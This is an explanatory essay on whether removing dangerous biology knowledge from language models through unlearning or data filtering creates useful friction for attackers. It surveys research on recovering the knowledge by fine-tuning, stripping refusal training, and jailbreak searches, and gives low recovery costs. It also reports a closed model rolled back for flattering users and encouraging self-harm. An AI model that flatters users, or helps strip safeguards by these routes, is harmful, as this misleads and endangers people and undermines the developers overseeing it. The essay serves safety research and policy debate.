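# Partial knowledge removal from AI models as friction for attackers

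## What partial knowledge removal is, and what counts as friction

Partial knowledge removal means removing knowledge of a dangerous subject from an AI language model in a way that leaves the knowledge recoverable with some effort. Developers and researchers have tried it mainly on biology that could help someone make a weapon. In published tests, testers have recovered much of the knowledge with enough effort. Supporters still think removal is worthwhile because the effort will deter some people. Critics think the effort is too small to matter to anyone who means harm.

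Suppose a developer wants to publish a capable model but worries about the virology knowledge it contains. The developer removes that knowledge, checks that the model now does little better than guessing on a virology test, and puts the files online. A stranger downloads them, trains the model further on virology text, and finds that it scores higher on the same test. The dispute is over how much effort the retraining took, and whether that would have been enough to make the stranger give up.

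The stranger can do this because the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests through an interface, so it can screen requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI rolled back an update of its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it does not control the existing copies. Users can also switch off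 any screening software that ships with an open-weight model. Lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, but users can change those by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data.

### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place. A user who finds wording that gets past the refusal can get that knowledge. If the model's weights are open, the user can also fine-tune it to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

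Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. It needs two sets of text: forget data, which covers the subject to remove, and retain data, which covers everything to keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between a question and an answer. Training pushes the activations in a set direction when the model reads forget data, and keeps the model close to its original state when it reads retain data. The appeal of unlearning is that a user who talks the model out of its refusals still gets nothing useful about the chosen subject.

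Li and colleagues intended their scheme for closed models, though. A customer may fine-tune the model through the provider's interface, perhaps putting dangerous knowledge back in, but the provider always trains last, unlearning that knowledge again before serving the result. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the model can train it after the provider has finished. Much of the later argument about unlearning comes from using it in this setting.

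A developer that filters data removes documents on the chosen subject before training the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) flagged suspect documents using a list of telltale terms, which took little compute. In one version of their pipeline, they then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to exclude. The developer has to decide on the filter before an expensive training run and finds out only afterwards whether it worked, but the weights are never trained on the excluded documents.

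### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

Unlearned and filtered models can look the same from outside because both do badly on questions about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who argued that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. They argued that it typically adds a thin layer on top, which they call a "wrapper", and that a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives the capabilities beneath. Most unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning. If their argument holds for unlearning, an unlearned model's knowledge of virology is suppressed, meaning that the model still contains it but no longer expresses it. If a filter caught what it should, the knowledge is absent from the filtered model because the model never learned it.

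An evaluator can test the difference. Suppose a developer tries to remove several hundred facts, none of which helps anyone guess another. The evaluator retrains the model on half of them and asks it about the other half. If its answers on the second half improve a great deal, those facts must still have been in the weights, because the retraining could not have taught them. If its answers stay poor, the facts were probably removed.

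The difference between suppressed and absent knowledge matters a good deal for the stranger, who can revive suppressed knowledge without already having it, because a modest sample of related text may bring back far more than the sample contains. To supply absent knowledge, the stranger must find documents that cover it and know enough to recognise the right ones. Absence should therefore be harder to reverse than suppression.

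But filters miss some documents, and a filtered model still knows general biology, which gives it a head start over an untrained model in learning the missing part. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether models can piece together unsafe capabilities from harmless documents that a filter lets through. Both methods therefore count as partial removal.

Recovery means bringing removed knowledge back, usually by fine-tuning, to the level of a comparable model that never lost it. (The term is loose for a filtered model, which learns the material for the first time during fine-tuning, but the attacker gets the same result.) Recovery cost is the resources this requires. Researchers usually report it in training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights on a batch of text, or in tokens, the word fragments used to count text. They can also report it as computation, conveniently measured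 in exaFLOPs (10^18 arithmetic operations each). Recovery cost also includes money, data and skill, which experiments seldom measure. Tamper resistance describes the same thing from the defender's side, as the amount of modification to the weights that a safeguard withstands before it fails.

### The test behind most of the numbers

Researchers need a test to tell whether knowledge has gone or come back, but a public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on material that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any sensitive or export-controlled material. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, comes with a set of biology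 papers that researchers commonly use as forget data. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP documents as forget data, with Wikipedia text as retain data, on two small models.

A low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks what it would need to help with a weapon, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it could help. As Li and colleagues say, a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The test also does not measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet.

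The questions in WMDP-Bio are also flawed. Blind guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A model could score much higher by getting better at multiple-choice tests without getting better at biology, so a claim of recovery that rests only on the original test deserves some suspicion. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare options.

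The proxy's harmlessness also affects how much effort it takes to restore the knowledge. Experimenters who want to restore WMDP-Bio knowledge can use a ready-made collection of suitable papers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a comparable collection on dangerous material would be substantially harder to build, though they say that how the effort of building one relates to what a model gains from it is poorly understood.

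### Friction

Friction is the extra effort, skill, time or money that misuse takes when a safeguard makes it harder but not impossible. Prevention means the misuse cannot happen by that route at all. For example, a developer that never releases a model's weights prevents strangers from retraining them, as long as its security holds. Casper and colleagues think prevention is no longer possible once the weights are public, and that resistance to tampering "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous".

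The components of friction, such as skill, computation and data, do not all increase together. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run more, and that a few thousand further steps add very little expense. Skill is therefore an obstacle at the start, and the expense of computation grows slowly after that. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main bottleneck, and suggest that it could cost tens of thousands of dollars, based on the more than $200,000 it cost to develop WMDP. That inference looks weak, because Li and colleagues give that sum as the cost of the expert-written questions, and an attacker needs training documents far more than test questions.

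The idea of protecting a system by making attacks more laborious is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure computers, plus two from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly. One of those two was the work factor, the amount of work a protection forces on an attacker. It is easy to calculate for passwords. Four lower-case letters allow about 457,000 combinations and eight allow about 209 billion, so four more characters make the attacker's search more than 450,000 times larger. According to a retrospective by Smith (2012) in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Saltzer and Schroeder hesitated over the principle because attackers in the 1970s often skipped the search and exploited some flaw in the system. Smith reports that most practitioners have since accepted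 the principle, but that work factors for different kinds of attack often can't be compared directly.

Knowledge removal has inherited both difficulties. A count of training steps looks like a count of password guesses, but it holds only for the recovery method the researchers tried, and a cleverer method may need far fewer. Published figures for the effort of recovery are therefore closer to upper limits on what a good attacker would need than to estimates of it. No one has found an equivalent of adding four characters to a password, an easy change for the defender that multiplies the attacker's work hundreds of thousands of times.

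Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, brought this way of thinking to models that anyone can download. They wanted to raise the "compute, data, and talent" that harmful adaptation needs, ideally to the point where an adversary "would rather start from scratch". That gives friction a natural ceiling, since nobody will pay more to repair a model than to build one. They also wrote it down as a formula. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the released model, $\theta_r$ a set of random weights, $D_n$ a collection of $n$ training examples for the harmful task, $f$ a way of fine-tuning and $M$ the resulting score on that task. The attacker's advantage from having the released model is

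$$E_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_f M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_f M(f(\theta_r, D_n)).$$

If the value is zero or below, downloading the model has saved the attacker no data. A companion measure gives the computation saved by starting from the released model instead of random weights to reach a fixed score.

Their method simulates the attack during training. At each round it fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps, measures the result, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well, while preserving performance on a permitted task. The trial was tiny and used a miniature version of BERT, an early language model. The permitted task was to identify people's professions from short biographies, and the stand-in for the harmful task was to identify their gender. The simulated attacker had 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings and still did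 about as badly as if it had started from random weights, at every amount of data tested. An older method of censoring the representations had no visible effect. The team measured only how much data an attacker would need, left computation for later work, and warned against over-confidence in such mechanisms.

When the biographies kept their pronouns, a model with random weights learned from ten examples to identify gender with over 90% accuracy. Henderson and colleagues had to neutralise the pronouns so that pretraining would give a model a real advantage for them to remove. A safeguard in a model's weights cannot add much friction to a task that is easy to learn without pretrained weights.

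### The attacker's decision

Suppose an attacker sees a chance $q$ of success, values success at $G$ and counts the trouble of trying as $c$. They go ahead if $qG$ exceeds $c$. Call the difference, $qG - c$, the attacker's margin. The gain need not be money, and few people will do the sum, but anyone who weighs whether something is worth the trouble is doing a rough version of it. Removal adds a barrier $b$ to $c$. This changes the outcome only for people whose margin is positive and no larger than $b$, because those with a larger margin still go ahead and those with a zero or negative margin would not have tried anyway.

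If recovery costs the equivalent of $2,000 in money and trouble, it stops a person who values the attempt at $500 but not a group that values it at $1 million. The barrier $b$ can also be lower than the full recovery cost, because the attacker may be able to get the knowledge from another model, a library or a copy that someone else has already restored. In that case, $b$ is only the cost of the easiest alternative. Henderson and colleagues note that when access to a model is restricted, malicious users can switch to an equally capable open model if even one exists without the restriction.

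Two people can accept the same estimate of the effort needed to recover removed knowledge and still disagree about whether removal is worth doing, if one expects many half-committed attackers with few resources to spare and the other expects a few determined ones.

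## The case for removal that can be undone

People who defend partial removal do not claim that it makes a model safe. O'Brien and colleagues call data filtering "a promising layer of defense". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more robust form of unlearning and presents it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk without eliminating it.

But they defend different things. Li and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues, defend unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues defend filtering, and think that methods applied after training have had persistently limited success in changing a model's knowledge. Others defend obstacles in general, and some of them would prefer obstacles outside the model. An argument that works for filtering may not work for unlearning.

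### Some attackers give up easily

In October 2026, RAND, an American policy research institute, published an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology. She said that safeguards in a model "might stop a lone actor" but that by themselves they "won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program". Stopping lone actors may be the best reason for having safeguards. A state programme can hire virologists, and a language model probably adds little to what they know. A more common worry is that models will help people who could not otherwise have come close to building a weapon. Li and colleagues feared that AI assistants would increase the number of attempts to build a biological weapon by helping people past the points where they get stuck. If most of the danger that a model adds comes from novices, a barrier that stops only novices removes much of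 it.

The case for removal that can be undone depends on three claims about novice attackers. Some of them must lack the skill or patience to retrain a model. Those novices must also have no easier way to get the knowledge, such as a copy of the model that someone else has already restored. And some of them must be able to carry out the rest of an attack, because otherwise removal only stops people who would have failed anyway.

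It is hard to show that many people meet all three conditions. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a sceptical essay from July 2026, suggests that the other costs of making a weapon may screen out low-budget attackers more than the cost of retraining does. People who can pay for laboratory work and weaponisation may not be put off by another $10,000. A defender of removal can answer that skill matters as well as money. A trained biologist with access to a laboratory may never have fine-tuned a model, and this is the sort of person the barrier has to stop. But the essay also argues that AI agents are getting better at this engineering, in which case the biologist can have an agent do the retraining and faces only the expense.

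How robust the removal must be also depends on the attacker. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) matches each kind of threat to the minimum robustness a useful defence would need. For example, a weak method is good enough where the only threat is people querying a model to extract copyrighted text. This supports the idea that imperfect removal can be worthwhile against limited attackers. According to the survey, the central open problem in the field is that defenders need more robustness than they can get.

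### The comparison with refusal training

Guerra's team at RAND evaluated a few open-weight models and found that removing their refusal training was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Supporters of knowledge removal say it should be judged against refusal training, the safeguard it would supplement, and not against perfect protection, which it falls well short of. Refusal training lasts for only a few steps of fine-tuning.

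*Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* (2026), an explainer for people who work in policy, argues that "'harder' matters when the current baseline is 'trivial.'" The remark is about a different technique, which adds text about well-behaved AI to the training data, but the same reasoning applies to data filtering, which the explainer separately calls promising.

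The argument works only if removal withstands much more than refusal training does, and most unlearning does not. Lee and colleagues say that a few steps of fine-tuning easily reverse current methods. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods tested prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough variations of the attack. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a 2024 post accompanying a paper by Deeb and Roger, concludes that current techniques are "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

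An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps explain why unlearning can look more effective than it is. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the first to imitate the second until their outputs were almost identical. When they then trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster. Much of the Korean it had learned earlier was still in its weights, even though its outputs no longer showed it.

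Their remedy is distillation, in which a model with random starting weights is trained to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so knowledge that does not show in those outputs mostly does not transfer. In their tests, the distilled models relearned the removed subject substantially more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. Filtering and distilled unlearning therefore compare well with refusal training, but ordinary unlearning has little advantage over it.

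A trivial barrier can be greatly improved and still be small. O'Brien and colleagues say the fine-tuning their filtered models withstood is, "in absolute terms", "not a very large amount".

The comparison also assumes that the developer would publish the model anyway, which is sometimes true. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety evaluations. If a developer will publish regardless, adding removal to refusal training is a gain. But removal may make things worse if it leads a cautious developer to publish a model that it would otherwise have kept on its own servers.

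A developer can guard against this by attacking its own model before deciding. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. A developer that runs this kind of test on a model with removed knowledge counts only the protection that remains after the attack.

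### What a jailbreak cannot draw out

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Li and colleagues argue that a jailbreak doesn't help an attacker if the model has lost the knowledge needed to answer. This matters most for closed models, where the usual objection to removal, that a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, is much weaker.

Li and colleagues tested this on a model with 34 billion parameters. They took one biology question and one cybersecurity question, adjusted the wording until the model refused to answer, and ran an automated search for text that would make it comply. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end chip.

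That is encouraging, but two questions and one kind of attack are little evidence. The knowledge also has to stay inaccessible under attacks nobody has tried yet, and *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* warns that people who find new jailbreaks can still extract information from models that were supposed to have lost it. If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, it is a second refusal that is harder to bypass with a prompt. Filtering holds up better against these attacks because a prompt cannot recover something the model never learned.

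Providers of closed models can also screen requests and answers, which reduces the need for removal. O'Brien and colleagues think such screening can greatly reduce successful attacks but is unlikely to stop all of them, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, notes that even heavily protected closed models remain susceptible to jailbreaks. When an attack gets through, what the model knows still affects what the attacker can learn from it.

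An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information on the removed subject when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They suggest that providers could connect a model to databases of sensitive biology only when it is serving trusted users. This would restrict access to databases the provider controls, but it would not stop someone from pasting in papers they had found themselves, although they would have to know which papers to look for.

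A capable model might work out the missing facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* argues that removal would still help if the provider monitors the model's written reasoning, at least for facts that take a lot of thinking to rediscover. The post is mainly about AI systems that might act against their developers, but a monitor that can spot a model working out dangerous biology should also help against human misuse.

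Removing dangerous knowledge also harms legitimate users. The method that Li and colleagues tested removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security too, and they acknowledge that unlearning can harm defenders as much as attackers. They propose giving approved users, such as virology researchers, access to the unrestricted model. The provider then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend, and an attacker who passes those checks gets the full model.

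### One obstacle among several

Guerra told RAND that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials and design, build, test, weaponise and release the biological agent. She says that attackers face technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole route. She also assumes that someone will find a way around any single measure, and concludes that "you need to create friction along the entire pathway."

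Guerra's team has a four-part strategy. The first part is to manage access to information, through stronger model safeguards and programmes that give vetted researchers more access than the public. The second is to keep the necessary DNA and RNA away from bad actors, for example by having suppliers screen orders. The third is to monitor in real time so that misuse is detected early. The fourth is to respond quickly and identify who was responsible, which might deter people from trying. Guerra thinks early detection and attribution might slow even a state. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the strategy includes nine measures, and Guerra described it as a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches".

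In the interview, Guerra does not mention unlearning or filtering. She calls tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but says it is unclear whether developers will ever achieve them. Her argument is therefore compatible with partial removal but does not recommend it. Others recommend it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists information removal alongside disease surveillance and checks before DNA synthesis as parts of a "strong layered defense". Li and colleagues call unlearning "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution" and also suggest universal screening of synthetic DNA orders. Özcan and colleagues regard making models harder to misuse as the first line of defence. They accept that researchers have criticised unlearning for damaging useful capabilities and being easy to circumvent, but think it is "far too early to dismiss".

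There is wide agreement that safeguards in models are not enough on their own. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, says developers must keep strengthening their guardrails, but that even strengthened guardrails are insufficient.

Adding obstacles helps only if getting past one does not get the attacker past the rest. An attacker who can fine-tune virology knowledge back into a model still has to get past a DNA supplier that checks its customers. Safeguards inside the same weights are less independent. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a safeguard added after training and found that each covered some of the other's weaknesses. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents.

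Removal also helps only if the attacker needs the removed information. If the difficult part of making a weapon is handling materials in a laboratory, removing information may stop hardly anyone who could have done that work.

This argument could also justify almost any measure, because almost any measure adds a little friction. Calling removal a layer therefore does not show that it is worth the effort. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the American think tank IFP, also aims to raise barriers to misuse, but it identifies synthetic DNA as the most promising place to intervene at present, because an order reveals both what someone wants and who they are. Defenders of removal need to show that it takes little effort, or that it stops people whom the other measures would miss.

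Filtering requires fairly little computation. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, although their filters also discarded a good deal of harmless text. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that distillation requires considerably more computation than ordinary unlearning, but they point out that many developers already distil models to make them cheaper to run and could add an unlearning step with little extra computation.

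### Time for other defences

A barrier that will eventually fail may still be useful if something better replaces it in time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* is pessimistic about current safeguards for open-weight models but calls them "best framed as a play to buy time". IFP makes the same case for friction in general. Getting medical countermeasures to billions of people could take years because of regulatory approvals and public attitudes. If an attack came soon, the response would look much like the one to COVID-19, with lockdowns while people waited. IFP therefore wants to delay bad actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities while governments and companies build better defences. Guerra told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which suggests that delay can still help.

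The delay has to last about as long as it takes to build defences, and someone has to be building them. Since no one can update the copies already downloaded, the protection on an open-weight model can only weaken as computing gets cheaper and attack methods improve. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* uses three years as an illustrative target for the delay and doubts that present safeguards come close. It adds that a safeguard which takes two years to develop may be out of date by the time it is ready, and that nothing forces every developer to adopt it. A single developer that publishes a similar model without the safeguard could end the delay.

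Delay might also help stop a particular plot, since longer preparation gives police or intelligence agencies more chances to notice it. How much it helps depends on how long the extra work takes. Suppose investigators have a 2% chance of discovering a plot in any week. Ten more weeks of preparation would give them about an 18% chance of discovering it during that time, but one more day would give them only about 0.3%.

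Even a ten-week delay would achieve little if the attacker spent it retraining a model at home. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* notes that there is typically no way to know when someone is using a locally run model to plan an attack, and the same is presumably true of retraining one. The extra time improves the odds of detection if the attacker has to do something that other people can see, such as renting computers or asking a specialist for help.

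## The case that the barrier is negligible

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Most critics of knowledge removal are more careful, accepting that recovering the knowledge takes some effort but arguing that the effort does not matter.

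Critics have several independent arguments. Some are meant to show that the barrier is close to zero, or soon will be. Another is that the barrier exists but doesn't stop anyone dangerous. Critics can also grant that removal stops a few people and still think it does more harm than good. A defender who answers one of these arguments still has to deal with the rest.

### Attackers adapt

Computer security practitioners usually judge a protection by how well it holds up against an opponent who has studied it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies that standard to models that anyone can download. It distinguishes average-case safety, meaning whether an ordinary user will accidentally remove a safeguard while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, from worst-case security, meaning whether any adversary at all can remove it.

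The argument depends on two premises. The first is that a safeguard fails to prevent a catastrophe if even one capable adversary can get past it. The second is that capable adversaries can get past existing safeguards. If both are true, the effort that knowledge removal adds for the average attacker hardly matters, because whoever causes a catastrophe will probably be more capable than average.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) turn this standard into a test in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They consider unlearning to have failed if any method can recover a significant part of the model's lost accuracy without changing its weights, or by training it on data that has little or nothing to do with the removed subject. They don't count recovery through retraining on the subject itself as a failure, because they think such relearning is unavoidable. Both unlearning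 methods they examined failed the test, and they question whether unlearning has any practical benefit over refusal training.

The same standard applies to published results. Qi and colleagues looked at a safeguard whose inventors had reported the average outcome of 28 simulated attacks. The average was good, but only two of the 28 attacks were of the most effective kind. A real attacker would use only that kind.

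Filtering may pass a test that unlearning fails, because unrelated data cannot revive something the model never learned. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery, and that filtering's measured advantage may be an artefact.

These critics do not oppose making attackers work harder. Peter Henderson, the lead author of *Self-Destructing Models*, also co-wrote the papers by Łucki and Qi.

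Defenders reply that stopping average attackers has some value. Qi and colleagues set aside defences that make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case, but say in a footnote that these "could be valuable in some way". They also describe a rating for burglary-resistant safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a safe is useful if someone is likely to respond to an alarm within that time, but an attacker working on a downloaded model at home can take as long as they like.

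On unlearning, the two sides mostly agree about the facts and disagree about which attackers count. On filtering, they also disagree about the facts.

### Recovery is cheap compared with a weapon

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the sceptical essay from July 2026, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that recovering the removed knowledge adds only a little to the cost of making a biological weapon, so anyone who can afford the rest can afford the recovery too.

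The essay estimates that undoing the filtering O'Brien and colleagues tested would cost about $200. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would cost closer to $50. In their own tests, they filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 even for their largest model.

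Suppose an attack would take $50,000 worth of money and effort without the safeguard, and recovering the removed knowledge adds $100. The barrier then stops only people who value the attempt at between $50,000 and $50,100, and there are probably few of them.

Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money, but the essay predicts that AI agents will take over the engineering, because AI companies are trying to automate AI research.

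Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable, but they note that some people may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model and that a suitable dataset may not always be available. Defenders of filtering can also argue that an attack may cost far less than $50,000 for someone who already works in a laboratory and can misuse an employer's equipment.

The two sides can agree on what the computation costs but differ over which attackers matter. The essay's argument is strongest for a group with a budget, and the reply for a lone biologist who has never trained a model.

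### One person can do the work for everyone

A restored model is a set of files, which are easy to copy. If one skilled person restores the removed knowledge and posts the result, everyone else only has to find and download it. The barrier then depends on whether anyone in the world is both able and willing to do this, not on the skill of the typical attacker.

This assumes that somebody will restore the model and publish it. That is likely if enough people are able to, even if each one probably won't. For example, if 500 people could restore a model, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so and publishing it, the chance that at least one would is over 99%.

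Critics can point to refusal training, which people already remove from open-weight models. Guerra told RAND that many capable actors can get a highly capable open-weight model and remove its refusals. Less capable people can then use the results. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reports tests by the *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice, describes thousands of altered models, with versions online that people with little technical expertise can easily get. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version like these.

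But those models had their refusals removed, which didn't require putting missing knowledge back. Defenders can reply that many people want a model that refuses less, while far fewer want one that has relearned a particular branch of virology. Someone who retrains a model to hurt people also has good reason not to advertise it. These differences weaken the comparison, but a virologist with an innocent purpose might still publish a retrained model.

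The dispute is about facts, namely whether people would publish models with restored knowledge and how easily an attacker could find them.

### The cost falls every year

If computing keeps getting cheaper and training methods keep improving, recovering the removed knowledge will cost less each year, while the safeguard in a downloaded model stays the same.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* makes this case most fully, estimating that costs fall by a factor of 1.4 to 4.2 a year. It argues that even an ideal safeguard would become less effective over time, because nobody would pay more to recover the removed knowledge than to train a model from scratch, and the cost of doing that is falling too. The real limit may be lower still, because training a general model includes a great deal of material that an attacker doesn't need. The essay also points out that the whole AI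 industry is working to make training cheaper, while only a few safety teams, academics and nonprofits are trying to make safeguards harder to remove.

The argument that costs will fall adds little to the previous one about the cost of a weapon. If a $200 cost doesn't deter any attacker who matters, a lower cost in a few years makes no difference. Falling costs matter more for safeguards that are much stronger than today's and might initially cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars to undo.

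The essay acknowledges that safeguards can delay attackers, and says the prospects would be better if the effort needed to recover removed knowledge rose steeply with model size. Its author knew of no published measurements of this at the time, but suspected that larger models might be easier to restore relative to their size because they learn more from each example.

Maiwald and colleagues have since measured this in protein models. They found that larger models needed more data to recover, though they too had expected that larger models might need less. Filtering had left the larger models further behind, and their faster learning during fine-tuning did not make up for it.

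Defenders can therefore reply that the barrier may grow with model size. Maiwald and colleagues say the cost "could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models". That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and a larger barrier would still shrink after release.

To settle this factual dispute, the two sides need to know how quickly the resources needed to recover removed knowledge fall, how much more recovery takes in larger models, and how long other defences will take to build.

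### The knowledge is available elsewhere

If an attacker can get the missing knowledge from another model or the scientific literature, removing it only adds the effort of switching sources. This argument assumes that the alternatives are nearly as useful and not much harder to access.

On this view, removal by one developer achieves little unless others do the same. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a similar difficulty with model testing. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation.

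A safeguard on a model can't prevent much misuse if the model adds little to what is already available. Comparing the model with the alternatives can show how much its release would add. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, even with web browsing, performed worse than o3, a closed model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" capability level for biological risk.

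Attackers may find it even easier to get the missing knowledge from the literature. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data for protein models is public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can give a language model the missing information through a search tool, the model is likely to offer limited uplift, because the attacker could use the search tool without the model. In that case, removing the knowledge from the model would do little to prevent harm, but leaving it in would not have added much danger either.

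Defenders can reply that a novice may not know which papers to look for, and that there may be fewer unfiltered alternatives in future, since Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as widely used in production models. Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the data. Their models did not readily generalise from one virus family to another and needed data from a family to predict its proteins well, so restricting that data could make the removed knowledge harder to recover.

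Whether the alternatives are good enough is a factual question, and the answer depends on the attacker. An expert may be able to work from literature that a novice can't use.

### A weak safeguard may encourage a risky release

Even a negligible barrier could do harm if it leads developers to publish a model they should have withheld. The argument holds only if developers or officials treat removal as a reason to approve a release and overestimate how much protection it gives.

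Qi and colleagues warn that flawed evaluations can create a "false sense of security" and affect policy and deployment decisions. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), says that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. So developers use the argument in public, although they might have released those models anyway.

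A small increase in releases could cancel out a small benefit. If removal prevents one in ten misuses of a released model, raising the chance of release from 50% to 56% makes the expected harm slightly larger than before.

Defenders reply that developers can attack their own models before deciding, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Qi and colleagues also want developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand. This reply works if developers test thoroughly and act on the results. The dispute is again about facts, but more about how developers and officials behave than about how attackers do.

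### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept that removal is reversible and that other safeguards are needed. They disagree on four points:

1. **The size of the barrier.** Critics emphasise low computing bills and the likelihood that attackers will find better methods. Defenders emphasise the cost of good data and the skill needed to use it, and think filtering is much harder to undo than unlearning.
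2. **Who has to pay, and for how long.** The barrier is much more useful if every attacker has to restore the model separately than if one person can do it for everyone. It also matters whether the cost stays high for long enough to build other defences.
3. **The value of the missing knowledge to an attacker.** Removal can help only if the knowledge would have brought someone closer to carrying out an attack, and if they could not easily get it from another model or from publications.
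4. **The number of attacks averted.** This depends on how many attackers would give up because of the extra effort, and on whether the safeguard leads developers to release models that they would otherwise have withheld.

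## How much work it takes to undo unlearning

Researchers have measured many times how much work it takes to undo unlearning, and it usually takes very little. On a model with 8 billion parameters, most well-known unlearning methods fail within a hundred training steps, which costs a few cents in computing. Some methods published in 2026 seem to last longer, but the researchers testing them differed a good deal in how hard they tried to recover the knowledge.

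### From training steps to money

A recovery experiment fine-tunes an unlearned model and records the first step at which its score on a test, often WMDP-Bio, reaches a target. The number of steps depends heavily on the starting score, the target and the training data. A model that starts at 25%, no better than guessing, needs a larger gain than one that starts at 40%. The natural target is the model's score before unlearning, though some researchers pick a round number. The training data can be anything from unrelated text to questions from the test itself, as long as the experimenter scores the model on other questions so that it can't pass by memorising answers.

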